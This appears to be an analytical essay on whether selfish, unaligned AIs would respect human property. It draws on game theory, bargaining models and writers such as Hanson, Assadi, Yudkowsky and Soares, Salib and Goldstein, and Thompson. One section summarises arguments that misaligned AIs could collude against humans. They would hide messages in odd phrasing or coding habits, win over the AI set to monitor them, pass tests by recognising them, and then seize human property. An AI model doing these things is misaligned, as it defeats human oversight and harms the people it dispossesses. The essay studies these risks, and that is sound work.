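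Sugden doubts that such a rule should be called mutually advantageous. He thinks customs of mutual aid probably grow out of agreements between pairs of people, such as two farmers who help each other with the harvest, and no selfish farmer would make that agreement with a neighbour who could never help him. He thinks protection for the vulnerable comes later. People may stretch the rule slightly, from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can", or they may find it inhumane to leave anyone out.

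Unaligned AIs would have no humane feelings to act on. But they would probably start with human law, in which humans already have good standing, so they might only have to keep an existing rule rather than extend their own rules to humans. They would also give up less than Vanderschraaf's providers do, because they would only have to leave alone what humans already owned, not give humans half of what they produced.

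Both advantages are weaker than they look. Eriksson points out that her argument covers restraint as well as sharing, because others gain nothing by holding back in exchange for good behaviour from someone who can't harm them. Vanderschraaf thought respect for property was one of the main things an agreement has to produce, so he criticised Gauthier for having bargainers start with property rights already restricting what they can do. Humans would benefit greatly if AIs started by accepting all existing human property rights, but selfish AIs would need a reason to go on accepting them.

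### An illustration with ten AIs

The following numbers are invented and serve only to show how the parts of the problem fit together. Ten AIs trade with each other, and each earns 1 unit per round. They discount the future at 0.9, meaning that a unit in the next round is worth 0.9 units now. Honest trade is therefore worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Suppose the AIs have a norm of never again trading with an AI that robs humans. If an AI robs humans for a gain of g, it gets 1 + g in that round and nothing afterwards. It has no incentive to rob them as long as 1 + g is no more than 10, so the norm deters any robbery worth up to 9 units without humans having to do anything.

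Now suppose the norm covers only AIs. An AI that robs another AI still loses all its future trade, so the AIs are as safe from each other as before. An AI that robs humans keeps trading and ends up with 10 + g, so the norm does not protect humans. This norm is just as stable as the first, because no AI can gain by changing its behaviour on its own.

A norm of second-class treatment can also be stable. Suppose the AIs permanently shun an AI that robs another AI, but shun one that robs humans for only one round. An AI that robs humans gets 1 + g now and nothing in the next round, then resumes trade worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. This deters only robberies worth up to 0.9 units, so humans would be safe from petty theft but could still lose their land.

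So far only one AI at a time has changed its behaviour. All ten could also agree to drop humans from the norm together, and then nobody would be left to shun them for it. They might hesitate because the rules that protect AIs could become less secure. Suppose that dropping humans adds a 2 percent chance per round that all the rules collapse and trade ends. Each AI's future trade is then worth

1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 8.5

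instead of 10. Dropping humans pays once each AI's share of what they take exceeds about 1.5 units. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of collapse.

| Added chance of collapse per round | Value of trade to each AI | Share above which dropping humans pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 1 | 9 |

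If collapse is certain, the AIs as a group need to gain 9 units, the same as the lone robber, because they too lose all future trade. If there is no added chance of collapse, any gain is enough. For a given amount of human property, the dispute therefore depends on the added chance of collapse, which nobody has measured. That chance is large if owners who watch others lose everything fear that they will be next, as Assadi argues, and close to zero if the AIs see a clear distinction between humans and themselves and trust each other to take only from humans.

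More patient AIs would be more reluctant to commit the robbery. At a discount of 0.99, honest trade is worth 100 units, and a 2 percent chance of collapse per round reduces this to about 34. Each AI would then need to gain more than 66 units from the robbery to make it worthwhile. Even a 0.1 percent chance would reduce the value of trade by about 9 units. Patient AIs would also put a higher value on land that yields an income for many years, but they would still be more reluctant to steal it. If the income from the stolen property was steady and would end along with trade, then at a 2 percent chance of collapse each AI would need to add 18 percent to its income at a discount of 0.9, and 198 percent at 0.99.

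The same arithmetic applies to a small levy on human wealth. It might bring each AI only 0.1 units and add only a 0.05 percent chance of collapse. That added chance would mean an expected loss of about 0.045 units for each AI, so each would expect to gain from the levy. If several years then passed without trouble among the AIs, they might conclude that the danger was even smaller than they had thought and raise the levy.

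### Whether the AIs would carry out the punishment

In the example, each AI trades with nine others, so an AI that shuns a robber loses a ninth of its income, or about 1.1 units over the whole future. It will accept this loss only if it expects to lose more by continuing to trade with the robber, for example because the other AIs would then shun it too. To do that, they need to know what happened.

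In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) studied communities whose members tell each other about cheats and shun them. They found that a victim may prefer to start cheating too, instead of reporting truthfully what happened to her. If cheats are never forgiven, this temptation means the community can't support more cooperation in any relationship than the two partners could enforce by themselves. An AI and a helpless human could enforce none by themselves, so if the result applied to them directly, shunning by other AIs would not protect the human.

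This finding may not apply directly, because a human with nothing to withhold can't cheat anyone and has little reason to stay quiet. The other AIs would still have to believe the human or be able to check the report. Ali and Miller also found that communities can do better if they eventually forgive. However, forgiveness lowers the penalty. If the ten AIs shunned a robber for ten rounds instead of forever, they would deter robberies worth up to about 5.9 units instead of 9.

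In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) studied large groups in which some members may behave the same way whatever the others do. If these members never contribute to a public good, voluntary contributions break down, even when the group can pay contributors. The group can still provide the good if it can penalise non-contributors.

If punishing AIs that rob humans made all property safer, it would be a public good, because every AI would benefit whether or not it helped punish them. Among millions of AIs, some would probably have goals that never gave them a reason to refuse a profitable deal with a robber. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that a large population makes it harder for AIs to plot against humans in secret. But a large population can also make voluntary shunning of robbers harder to sustain.

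AIs would have the same difficulty protecting each other, so they would have a strong reason to find a remedy, such as courts that impose fines. These courts could protect humans very effectively if the AIs let humans bring cases.

### Choosing rules without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a way of choosing fair rules that doesn't rely on threats. People imagine choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their class or race will be. Rawls argued that they would choose a society in which even the worst-off live well, since any of them might end up in that position. If AIs chose their norms this way, and each had to allow for the possibility of being human, a rule that protected only AIs would be too risky.

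Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety answers in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AIs might leave humans out of the exercise, just as humans who imagine themselves behind the veil of ignorance rarely consider that they could turn out to be cows. In a passage that Sugden quotes, Rawls himself left out, for the time being, people whose permanent disabilities or mental disorders are so severe that they can't be cooperating members of society in the usual sense.

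Unlike cows, humans can understand and negotiate contracts and keep promises, which might matter to an AI. Hendrycks allows that AIs might adopt a morality like Immanuel Kant's, which forbids treating any being that can reason merely as a means. Such AIs would have a duty not to lie to humans or kill them, though they wouldn't necessarily care whether humans had good lives. But Hume's imaginary creatures could reason too, and he still thought that justice didn't apply to them. If protection depends on the ability to retaliate, humans would be in the same position as cows.

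Even AIs that included humans behind the veil of ignorance might not choose rules that protected them. Hendrycks cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people behind the veil would try to raise average welfare instead of protecting the worst-off. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 8 trillion AIs, so anyone behind the veil has about a 0.1 percent chance of being human. Suppose also that taking everything from humans would lower each human's welfare by 100 units and raise each AI's by 0.2 units. Average welfare would rise by about 0.1 units, so someone choosing as Harsanyi expected would approve, while someone who followed Rawls and protected the worst-off would refuse.

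A more basic difficulty is that the veil is imaginary. An AI that knows it isn't human gains nothing for itself by pretending it might be. It would take the exercise seriously only if it already cared about fairness to humans, in which case it would not be unaligned. Hendrycks makes the related point that an agent may know what is right and still act on selfish motives.

In Vanderschraaf's game, by contrast, the players don't know who will be inactive next, so even selfish players have a reason to protect inactive people. AIs would also face some uncertainty, since any of them might become obsolete or lose a war. But they would be unsure whether they counted as human only if the boundary between humans and AIs became blurred. For example, an AI built partly from a scan of a human brain might not know whether the other AIs would class it as human, and would then have a selfish reason to oppose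 treating humans and AIs differently.

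## The argument that AIs would keep rules for each other and leave humans out

Hanson, Assadi and Barnett's arguments all depend on other AIs being worried when an AI robs a human. Their critics think AIs could protect each other while taking whatever they liked from humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it with present methods, make this case in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*.

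In this argument, two AIs agree that each will leave the other's things alone unless they first negotiate a trade. That agreement already gives both of them what they want, so neither gains anything by adding that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who couldn't do much to defend it. Countries often keep treaties because war would be worse for them, but a fishing treaty between France and Spain doesn't give Portugal any fishing rights.

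### The farmer and the hen

Assadi and Barnett would reply that an AI that robs humans gets a reputation as a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he will burgle the neighbours. An AI could likewise disregard humans' property rights while respecting those of other AIs, and the other AIs would know this.

How much robbing a human hurts an AI's reputation depends on how often honest AIs would do the same. Suppose that one AI in ten would cheat other AIs, and that 90 percent of these cheats would also rob a human if they had the chance. If honest AIs would rob humans just as readily, the chance that a robber is a cheat stays at 10 percent. But if only 5 percent of honest AIs would rob a human, the chance rises to about 67 percent, and the robber's partners have good reason to stop dealing with it. Either pattern can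 sustain itself, because honest AIs risk their reputations by robbing humans only if most other honest AIs leave humans alone.

The comparison with the hen fits the later stages better than the start. No law has ever said that a hen owns her eggs, but humans will begin as the legal owners of nearly everything, and the first AIs to do business will do it under human law. An AI that emptied a pensioner's bank account at that stage would resemble a man who steals from a neighbour with dementia. The neighbour can't retaliate and may not notice, but people who hear about the theft will stop lending the man money. Once the AIs have changed the law so that humans own nothing, taking from humans breaks no rule, and the AI is in the farmer's position. The comparison shows how AIs could be comfortable excluding humans once such a law is in place, but not how they would come to change the law.

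### A city governed by mice

*If Anyone Builds It* uses an analogy to argue that human ownership would not last. It describes a city whose founders put ordinary mice in charge. The mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. By law they also own most of the property, and the human residents have to obey them. Anyone could predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power and that later laws would no longer give most of the property to mice, even though nobody could predict the date of the revolution or the constitution that would follow it.

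Pressure on such an arrangement might also increase over time. Beren considers a world in which AIs copy themselves until they reach the limit of the available energy. There, the AIs would see a sunny field that a human keeps for horses as more wasteful every year.

The example treats governing and owning as the same thing, but it's possible to own property without governing. A six-year-old who inherits a factory owns it without running it, and keeps it because a court will punish a trustee who steals from her. The mice might lose the city hall but keep a granary, if the humans had some reason to let them. The example makes it likely that humans would lose control of the law, and probably most of their wealth. It gives much less guidance on whether they would keep a small protected share, as second-class owners, or lose everything.

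### How AIs could come to trust each other

AIs that judge each other by reputation have at least some reason to care how they look. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs may not need reputations, because they could check each other's intentions directly. This would undermine the second premise, that AIs need general rules against theft and violence. Writers on the subject have proposed three main ways AIs could check each other's intentions.

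| Method | What it requires | Could humans take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting each other's code or weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves) | The ability to tell from them what an AI will do, and proof that the AI on show is the one that is running | Humans would probably have to rely on another AI's reading |
| Designing an enforcer together | Enough skill to find flaws that the other side has hidden, and enough power in the enforcer's hands to punish a cheat | They could help pay for it, but probably couldn't check the design |
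| Merging goals in a single successor | An exact statement of each side's goals, agreement on how much each counts, and a handover of resources | They would first have to know how to build human goals into an AI |

One objection to inspection is that nobody can read a neural network well enough. Assadi argues that such networks are opaque even to themselves, and resemble brains more than formally verifiable software. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a sceptical forum post, compares the idea to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. But this objection applies to present networks. An AI that far outperformed human researchers might learn to read them, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AIs could redesign themselves to be easier for other AIs to read. An AI might still refuse inspection, since weights that revealed its honesty could also reveal its military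 plans.

Testing an AI may be easier than reading it. Assadi told Filan that before starting a business with somebody, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand scenarios to see whether they would commit fraud. He thinks humans could take part in this kind of deal, perhaps through models trained on human data. Such models might reassure an AI about a human partner, but the human would still have no comparable way to test the AI, because it might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

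Assadi calls a jointly designed enforcer a "treaty bot" and expects it to have weaknesses. One side could hide a back door in it during construction, and a less sophisticated side might lack the skill to find it. Humans would be the least sophisticated side. If an AI offered them ten designs, nine of them rigged, and they couldn't tell the difference, they would have a 10 percent chance of choosing the one that wasn't rigged. AIs of roughly equal skill would have better odds against each other. The risk of back doors therefore makes treaties among AIs less reliable, and treaties between AIs and humans even less so.

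Merging would be the most complete way for AIs to avoid disputes, since it would leave no separate parties. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on others, because the managers of a large company may serve themselves instead of its owners. Two AIs might find merging more attractive, because they could build a third AI to pursue the goals of both. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* raises this possibility in response to Hanson's comparison with retiring abroad. Hanson expected humans to be safe under the laws that robots need to keep the peace among themselves, but robots that had merged into one would no longer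 need those laws.

Some also doubt that AIs could easily merge. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* describes it as increasingly plausible that AIs won't have explicit utility functions (scores that rank every outcome), in which case they would find merging about as hard as humans do. Two months after proposing the idea of merging, Dai (2008) pointed out in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may be unable to agree on a successor that is also rational by those standards.

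For example, two equally strong AIs might want the same island and be unable to divide it, so they would both accept a coin toss. If they merge into a successor that follows standard decision theory, it will never strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, so it could do just as well by giving the island to one side. The AIs could toss the coin before they merge, but the loser would then have less reason to merge.

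### AI alliances against humans

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that unaligned AIs would conspire against humans even though they have different goals and no loyalty to each other. It challenges a plan that some people hope will keep powerful AIs under control, which is to play them off against each other, for example by making one supervise another and rewarding it for reporting misconduct.

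The post begins with a rather exotic argument about AIs that cannot talk to each other. Good reasoners get more alike as they improve, because there is a best thing to do in a given situation with given goals. A superintelligent AI could therefore predict how the others will reason by looking at its own reasoning. If it finds that it would join a conspiracy and share the gains honestly, it can expect the same of them. Humans reason too differently to be part of this. The post compares humans to one of three suspects whom the police question separately. The other two know each other so well that their alibis match without rehearsal, so the third man's story looks like a lie, although nobody meant to frame him.

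Assadi accepts that an AI that knows another well enough to simulate it could use the simulation to decide how to deal with the other AI. He doesn't believe this works between strangers, because an AI can imagine strangers making any demands at all. Reasoning alike doesn't guarantee that AIs will cooperate when their goals differ. For example, two chess grandmasters can often predict each other's moves, but each still tries to win.

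If the AIs can communicate, they may not need any of this. The post suggests that they could hide messages in slightly odd phrasing or unusual programming habits that no human would notice. Humans might assign another AI to look for these messages, but the first one it found might persuade it to change sides. The AIs could then plan to remove the humans and build a common successor later. Ten equal AIs would each have a 10 percent say in the successor's goals. Admitting humans as an equal eleventh party would reduce each AI's say to about 9.1 percent and give it nothing it cared about in return.

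The "common-sense" part of the argument, which doesn't depend on hidden messages, is that powerful parties often combine to exploit weaker ones even when they hate each other. The post attributes this to the powerful parties' ability to talk to each other faster and more often. Every extra round of talks gives them a chance to adjust the bargain in their own favour. AIs that exchanged one proposal per second and consulted humans once a day would complete 86,400 rounds between consultations.

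The post tells a story about a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe who meets two rival industrial nations. He offers to guide one to the resources it wants and lead the other into a trap. The offer is good, and his chosen partner seriously considers it. But the two nations understand each other far better than he understands either, and they meet many times before he sees his partner again. At one of these meetings, his partner hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another dispute. The rival guesses the rest and makes a better offer, and the two nations divide the territory. In the AI version, humans offer an AI two extra paperclips for informing on another AI while the two AIs are discussing how to split a galaxy.

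A commenter objected that colonial powers often fought each other and that tribes took sides, some with better results than others. Frequent contact among insiders also doesn't always lead to a conspiracy. Prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and see each other far more often than they see any one defendant, yet the courts mostly work. But lawyers couldn't overpower everyone else if they tried, so a closer comparison to superintelligent AIs would be a conspiracy of all the judges, police officers and soldiers in a country.

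Another commenter thought that engineers could prevent collusion by giving AIs no opportunity for it. An AI might evaluate a patient's treatment, forget the case within milliseconds, and then check the stability of a building, without knowing who had sent the request or whether anyone was watching. This could be a useful precaution while humans design the systems. But an AI that forgets everything between tasks can't own property or build a reputation either, so it is not the kind of AI the hypothesis describes.

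The blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to writers who hope that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the United States Constitution. It raises the possibility that AIs would voluntarily accept such checks in their dealings with each other but still treat humans as an unchecked government would. If a human complained about one AI, the others might have no interest in the complaint, even if they were independent of that AI.

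### Why bargains among AIs could still fail

Assadi doubts that AIs would coordinate perfectly because of two obstacles, private information and promises that the other side can't rely on. Fearon used the same two obstacles to explain war between rational states.

Suppose two AIs dispute a territory worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units in a fight, whoever won. If both know that their chances are even, each expects 50 − 10 = 40 units from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. But if each has secret weapons and believes it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each expects 65 units from fighting. Both would then want at least 65 units to settle, which adds up to 130, more than the territory is worth. Each could show the other its weapons, but that might teach the other how to defeat those weapons.

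AIs can have trouble trusting each other's promises even when nothing is secret. Suppose two AIs agree on a division, and both can see that one of them will be strong enough in a year to take the rest. The other has little reason to trust its promise not to do so, and may prefer to fight now.

AIs can have different goals without going to war. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* notes that simple economic models treat people as entirely misaligned with each other and still predict that they will usually trade, and concludes that AIs may well compromise with humans. The same reasoning suggests that AIs will try hard to compromise with each other, and they could agree to divide up what humans own.

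If AIs can't fully verify each other's promises, they will have to judge each other partly by past behaviour, as Assadi says, and will still need norms. This supports the second premise but does little to support the third, that robbing humans would put an AI in danger from other AIs. Even in a society that relies on reputation, farmers can take eggs from hens without harming their reputation with other people.

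Assadi's better answer to the hen is that the line need not fall between AIs and humans. He expects AIs and humans to work together for a long period because they have different combinations of abilities. A human who can solve olympiad mathematics problems can generally book a flight, but when Assadi wrote in January 2026, the smartest AIs could solve such problems but still struggled to book flights. If such mismatches persist, AIs will not go in a single moment from being unable to take part in the economy to no longer needing anyone else in it. Meanwhile, AIs and humans would become partners, creditors and fellow shareholders. A shipping company might belong to 40 humans and 6 AIs, and the AIs couldn't seize the humans' shares without alarming the company's lenders.

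AIs would also differ in how well they coordinate. If the best coordinators excluded everyone who couldn't match them, they would exclude many AIs along with the humans, and those AIs would have a reason to object. Filan worries about a sudden improvement in coordination comparable to the appearance of language. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every such ability. Assadi replies that some AIs may miss the next improvement and still be useful, and that the AIs that do get it may fear being left behind by a later one.

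If AIs and humans owned companies together, excluding humans would be more expensive, but shareholder registers would still show which shares humans owned. During the First World War, the United States seized German-owned shares in American companies, while American investors kept theirs. The Germans were enemy aliens whose government could retaliate, but the seizure didn't destroy the American stock market. AIs could similarly seize the human-owned shares in a company and keep their own. They would be most likely to hesitate if loans and guarantees tied humans so closely to weaker AIs that ruining one group would bankrupt the other.

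### If one AI dominates

All of this assumes that several AIs remain separate. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to call whether a single AI will dominate, but their best guess is that one will pull ahead. They also complain that a plan which depends on AIs struggling to coordinate is "not off to a good start". In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, another page of the supplement, they note that ChatGPT was almost alone in its class when it came out, even though other companies were working on similar systems.

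They also argue that small differences between systems can have enormous effects. If each neutron in a nuclear chain reaction triggers the release of 1.02 more on average, one neutron becomes about 400 million after 1,000 generations, but at 0.98 the reaction dies out. They suspect that some similar threshold separates present AIs from AIs that could develop their own technology, much as one separates chimpanzees from humans. But they acknowledge that ChatGPT's rivals did catch up. An early lead matters only if the leader can use it to stop the others before they cross the threshold too.

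Millions of AIs may also amount to only a few parties. *If Anyone Builds It* counts any number of copies as one AI if they all work towards the same end. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would effectively make nearly all the decisions. This weakens the argument that a conspiracy among millions of AIs would leak. Copies that share a goal, such as finding more digits of pi, have little reason to inform on each other, so the conspirators might need to win over only about ten parties.

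Whether one AI could stop its rivals depends heavily on the speed of progress. Suppose the leader is eight weeks ahead. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every year, the leader is about 11 percent more efficient than its nearest rival. If it doubles every week, the leader is 256 times as efficient, and could be far too strong for the others to resist.

Progress that fast would probably require AIs to improve their own software in a runaway loop. Assadi's estimate of a 5 to 10 percent chance of this is a personal judgement based on thin evidence. He considers the figures for the chess program Stockfish the most reliable of that evidence, and they also give the least support to a runaway loop. In most fields with good measurements, such as soybean farming, doubling effort less than doubles output, though semiconductors have done much better. A lack of outside data would also hold AIs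 back more in some subjects than in others, since they could discover new facts about chess from inside a data centre but not new facts about geography.

An explosion might also come with little warning, because research can't go much faster while humans still do a large part of it. If AIs did a quarter of the work instantly and humans took as long as before on the rest, research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. If AIs did 95 percent, it would go 20 times as fast. Steady progress while AIs do only part of the research is therefore weak evidence against an explosion later.

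Filan asked Assadi about one AI that slowly pulled far ahead without any rivals, and about twenty AIs that took off very quickly together. Assadi thought both would be worse for humans than gradual progress by many AIs, but not as bad as a single AI that took off quickly. Twenty AIs that outgrew the rest of the world economy within a few months would have had little time to form companies with humans or borrow from them, and might never have depended on human property law.

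The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that a nuclear-armed country might attack first if it believed a rival's AI was about to take over the world. Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain an AI that could get everything it needed by itself. For that danger he favours other remedies, such as punitive damages for companies that come close to setting off an intelligence explosion.

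## What humans could offer or withhold once AIs outperform them

The fourth premise is that the AIs' rules will still protect humans after humans have lost most of their leverage. Whether this is true depends partly on how long humans have something to trade and on what happens after that.

### Trade as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from present law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company can delete an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the police and courts will back the company. An AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to disable humans before they disable it, and humans who understand this have a reason to strike first. The authors illustrate the choice with invented payoffs:

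| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Against a peaceful opponent, attacking yields a payoff of 5,000, while staying peaceful yields 3,000. Against a hostile one, attacking yields 1,000 and staying peaceful yields 0. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

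Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts between humans and AIs instead of a peace treaty, because if one side broke a treaty by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the case. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and a court can enforce a deal of that size. If a surprise attack could earn either side 5,000 units and each deal earns each side 3, then both sides have earned more from trading after 1,667 deals. An attack would end all future deals, so both sides have a reason to keep trading.

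The argument only works if the AI is patient. The authors leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But discounting limits the total value of the deals, however many there are. With a discount factor of δ per deal, 3 units per deal are worth at most 3/(1 − δ) in total, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides make one deal a day, the AI must value a unit next year at at least about 80 percent of a unit today. If they make one deal a year, it must value a unit next year at more than 99.94 percent of a unit today.

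Trade also doesn't remove the danger of war through mistrust. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0. Peace therefore requires each side to expect the other to keep trading.

Salib and Goldstein cite encouraging evidence from human conflicts. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither example shows what happens when one side is better at everything and the other may have nothing to sell.

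The authors limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which would risk something by attacking them. They set aside AIs so powerful that they "may simply not need anything from humans". This excludes the situation that matters most for the fourth premise, but not every superintelligent AI, because one that still gained from human work could count as moderately powerful.

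Selling property would protect humans only temporarily. An AI that needs computers may at first do better by buying them from humans than by fighting for them. Once it has bought what it wants, humans have only their labour left to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that if this labour is worthless, the AI's best strategy is again to seize whatever humans still have.

They also explain why simpler rights would be fragile. Most of what AIs gained from a rule against deleting them, for example, would be a loss for humans, so humans couldn't credibly promise to keep the rule. The same problem could later affect rules that protect humans. If humans made nothing that AIs wanted, a rule that left them their farmland would disadvantage any AI that could use the land. AIs would have a selfish reason to keep such a rule only if it made their own property safer, as Assadi argues it would.

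### Comparative advantage

Humans might still find work after AIs become better at every task. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by performing it. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of income. An accountant takes twice as long and charges $300, so the lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant. Similarly, an AI that wants digits of pi might pay humans to maintain its computers, because using computing power to control repair robots would leave less for calculating digits. Noah Smith, an economics writer, argued in 2024 that most humans might keep well-paid jobs for this reason.

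Comparative advantage gives AIs a reason to hire humans only while AI labour is scarce. A lawyer may pay someone to do her taxes even if she would do them better, because her time is limited. An AI that needs more labour can copy itself onto another computer, so hiring a human saves it only the cost of that computer and its electricity. Salib and Goldstein recognise that AIs can copy themselves and that humans may not keep a comparative advantage.

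Humans also use resources that an AI could use. Suppose a technician's food, heating and transport take 10 units of energy a day, and an AI could do his job with 4. The AI will give him at most 4 units for his work, which isn't enough to live on. If he has 10 units of his own, both sides can still gain from trade. But if the AI takes his 10 units, it can do his job with 4 of them and use the other 6 for its own goals, such as calculating pi.

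Mohseni (2026) reports in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that Smith allows an exception: if energy can be turned into computing, starving humans to make more AI could be advantageous. Comparative advantage explains why two parties who keep what they own can gain by trading, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can earn a living or that the stronger one wouldn't gain more by robbery.

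AIs could still want humans for other reasons. Salib and Goldstein think robots could remain worse than human hands at certain delicate jobs. They also speculate that AIs trained on human writing might want humans to perform particular tasks. An AI that wanted to hear humans sing, for example, would have a reason to keep some of them alive, but it might need only a small number of singers.

### Why a stronger AI might take only part

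In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks how a selfish AI would treat humans if it wanted what they made. He imagines an unaligned AI that wants human-owned zinc to make paperclips. If human governments can punish theft at an acceptable cost, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson finds that even an AI too strong to punish might hold back.

Humans may be able to flee. This could happen if there are several AIs, each able to rob the humans in its own area but not the other AIs. If one takes everything, its humans move some of their production to a rival's area. Suppose an AI can either take 100 units now and 10 in each later round, or take 40 every round and keep its humans. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, taking 40 every round is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400 units, while taking everything is worth 100 + 0.9 × 10/(1 − 0.9) = 190. With these payoffs, the AI holds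 back if its discount factor is above about 0.67.

The AI never goes back to buying zinc, because taking it always costs less than paying for it. Competition keeps humans from being ruined but doesn't protect their property, while the AIs still can't rob each other. Thompson is arguing against the view that unaligned AI means catastrophe, but the humans in his account end up as second-class as people who doubt AIs would treat humans as equals would expect.

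Fleeing to a rival AI helps humans only if the rival takes less than the AI they are leaving, as Thompson assumes. He recognises that fleeing won't help if the AIs collude. The humans also have to be able to move their production, and a miner who moves to another area can take his skills but not the zinc deposit.

Humans who can't flee may still gain some protection from their productivity. If one AI controls them completely, its future income depends on their output. Thompson, following the economist Mancur Olson, calls this an "encompassing interest". Humans who lose everything have little reason to go on working, so a patient AI would tax them instead of taking everything they have. This would work even under a single dominant AI, so humans could survive even if the hypothesis's first premise were false.

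The AI might tax humans very heavily. Suppose that untaxed humans make 100 units a year, and that their output falls in proportion to the tax rate. The AI collects the most by taxing them at 50 percent, in which case they make 50 units and keep 25. If their output falls less as taxes rise, the best rate for the AI is higher. For example, if output is proportional to the fourth root of the share they keep, the AI does best with an 80 percent tax, which collects about 53 units and leaves them about 13.

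Thompson suggests that the AI might commit to a fixed tax, a cap on what it takes or a fair procedure before it confiscates anything, because humans who felt secure would produce more. These would be real legal rights, granted out of self-interest by an AI that didn't care about humans. But the AI would have no reason to keep them if they stopped benefiting it. Thompson applies the same logic to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would give its slaves food, health care and education where these increased their output.

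He expects superintelligent AIs to be patient because they have no natural lifespan, and he warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could backfire by making powerful ones more destructive. However, his model does not let the AI invest in replacing humans, which a patient AI has more reason to do than an impatient one. Suppose taxing humans brings in 25 units a round, while robots that cost 200 units to build would produce 60 a round on the same land. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tax is worth 250 and the robots are worth 600 − 200 = 400, so the AI replaces the humans. With a discount factor of 0.5, the robots' output is worth only 120, less than they cost to build, so the AI keeps taxing the humans.

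In Thompson's bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to rob humans and no stake in their future. Humans protect themselves by producing only enough to live on. This doesn't require a strike, because nobody has a reason to mine zinc that the AI would take. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Suppose delivered zinc is worth 8 units to the AI, and it could get 5 by doing something else without humans. It pays if it values a unit at the time of delivery at more than 5/8 of a unit now. The humans then deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

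Thompson adapted this model from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. Humans who sell on credit do better than those who pay the tax, because they are paid for their zinc. But in the model, the AI cannot force anyone to work. An AI that could credibly threaten to destroy a village unless the miners dug would not need to pay them. In all of Thompson's versions where the AI is too strong for humans to punish, it holds back because it wants something humans make. He supports this assumption with comparative advantage, so it has the same weakness as that argument.

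### How much humans would have to contribute

Mohseni's model gives a measure of how useful humans would have to be. It depends on three ideas:

- *Independence* is the fraction of its full output that an AI could still produce without human help. At 0 it can do nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need humans at all.
- The *pre-AI baseline* is how well off humans were before AI.
- The *disagreement point* is what each side would get if the two failed to reach an agreement.

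In bargaining theory, neither side accepts less than its disagreement point, which is what it would get if talks failed. If the AI can push humans off their land when talks fail, that loss sets their disagreement point, and they may accept a peaceful agreement that leaves them much worse off than before there was any AI.

Mohseni models humans' welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of all resources and s is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so sx is 1. To be equally well off afterwards, they need a share of 1/s, which keeps sx at 1. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for humans, that share is a tenth.

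An AI that doesn't care about humans won't give them a larger fraction of resources than the fraction of output it gains from their help. Suppose it could make 1,000 units with all the resources and human help. The table shows the most it would give humans, assuming a very small share is enough to keep them working.

| Output without human help | Fraction that humans add | Largest share the AI would give them | Compared with the tenth they need |
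|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 50% | Five times as much |
| 850 | 15% | 15% | One and a half times as much |
| 900 | 10% | 10% | Just enough |
| 950 | 5% | 5% | Half |
| 1,000 | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

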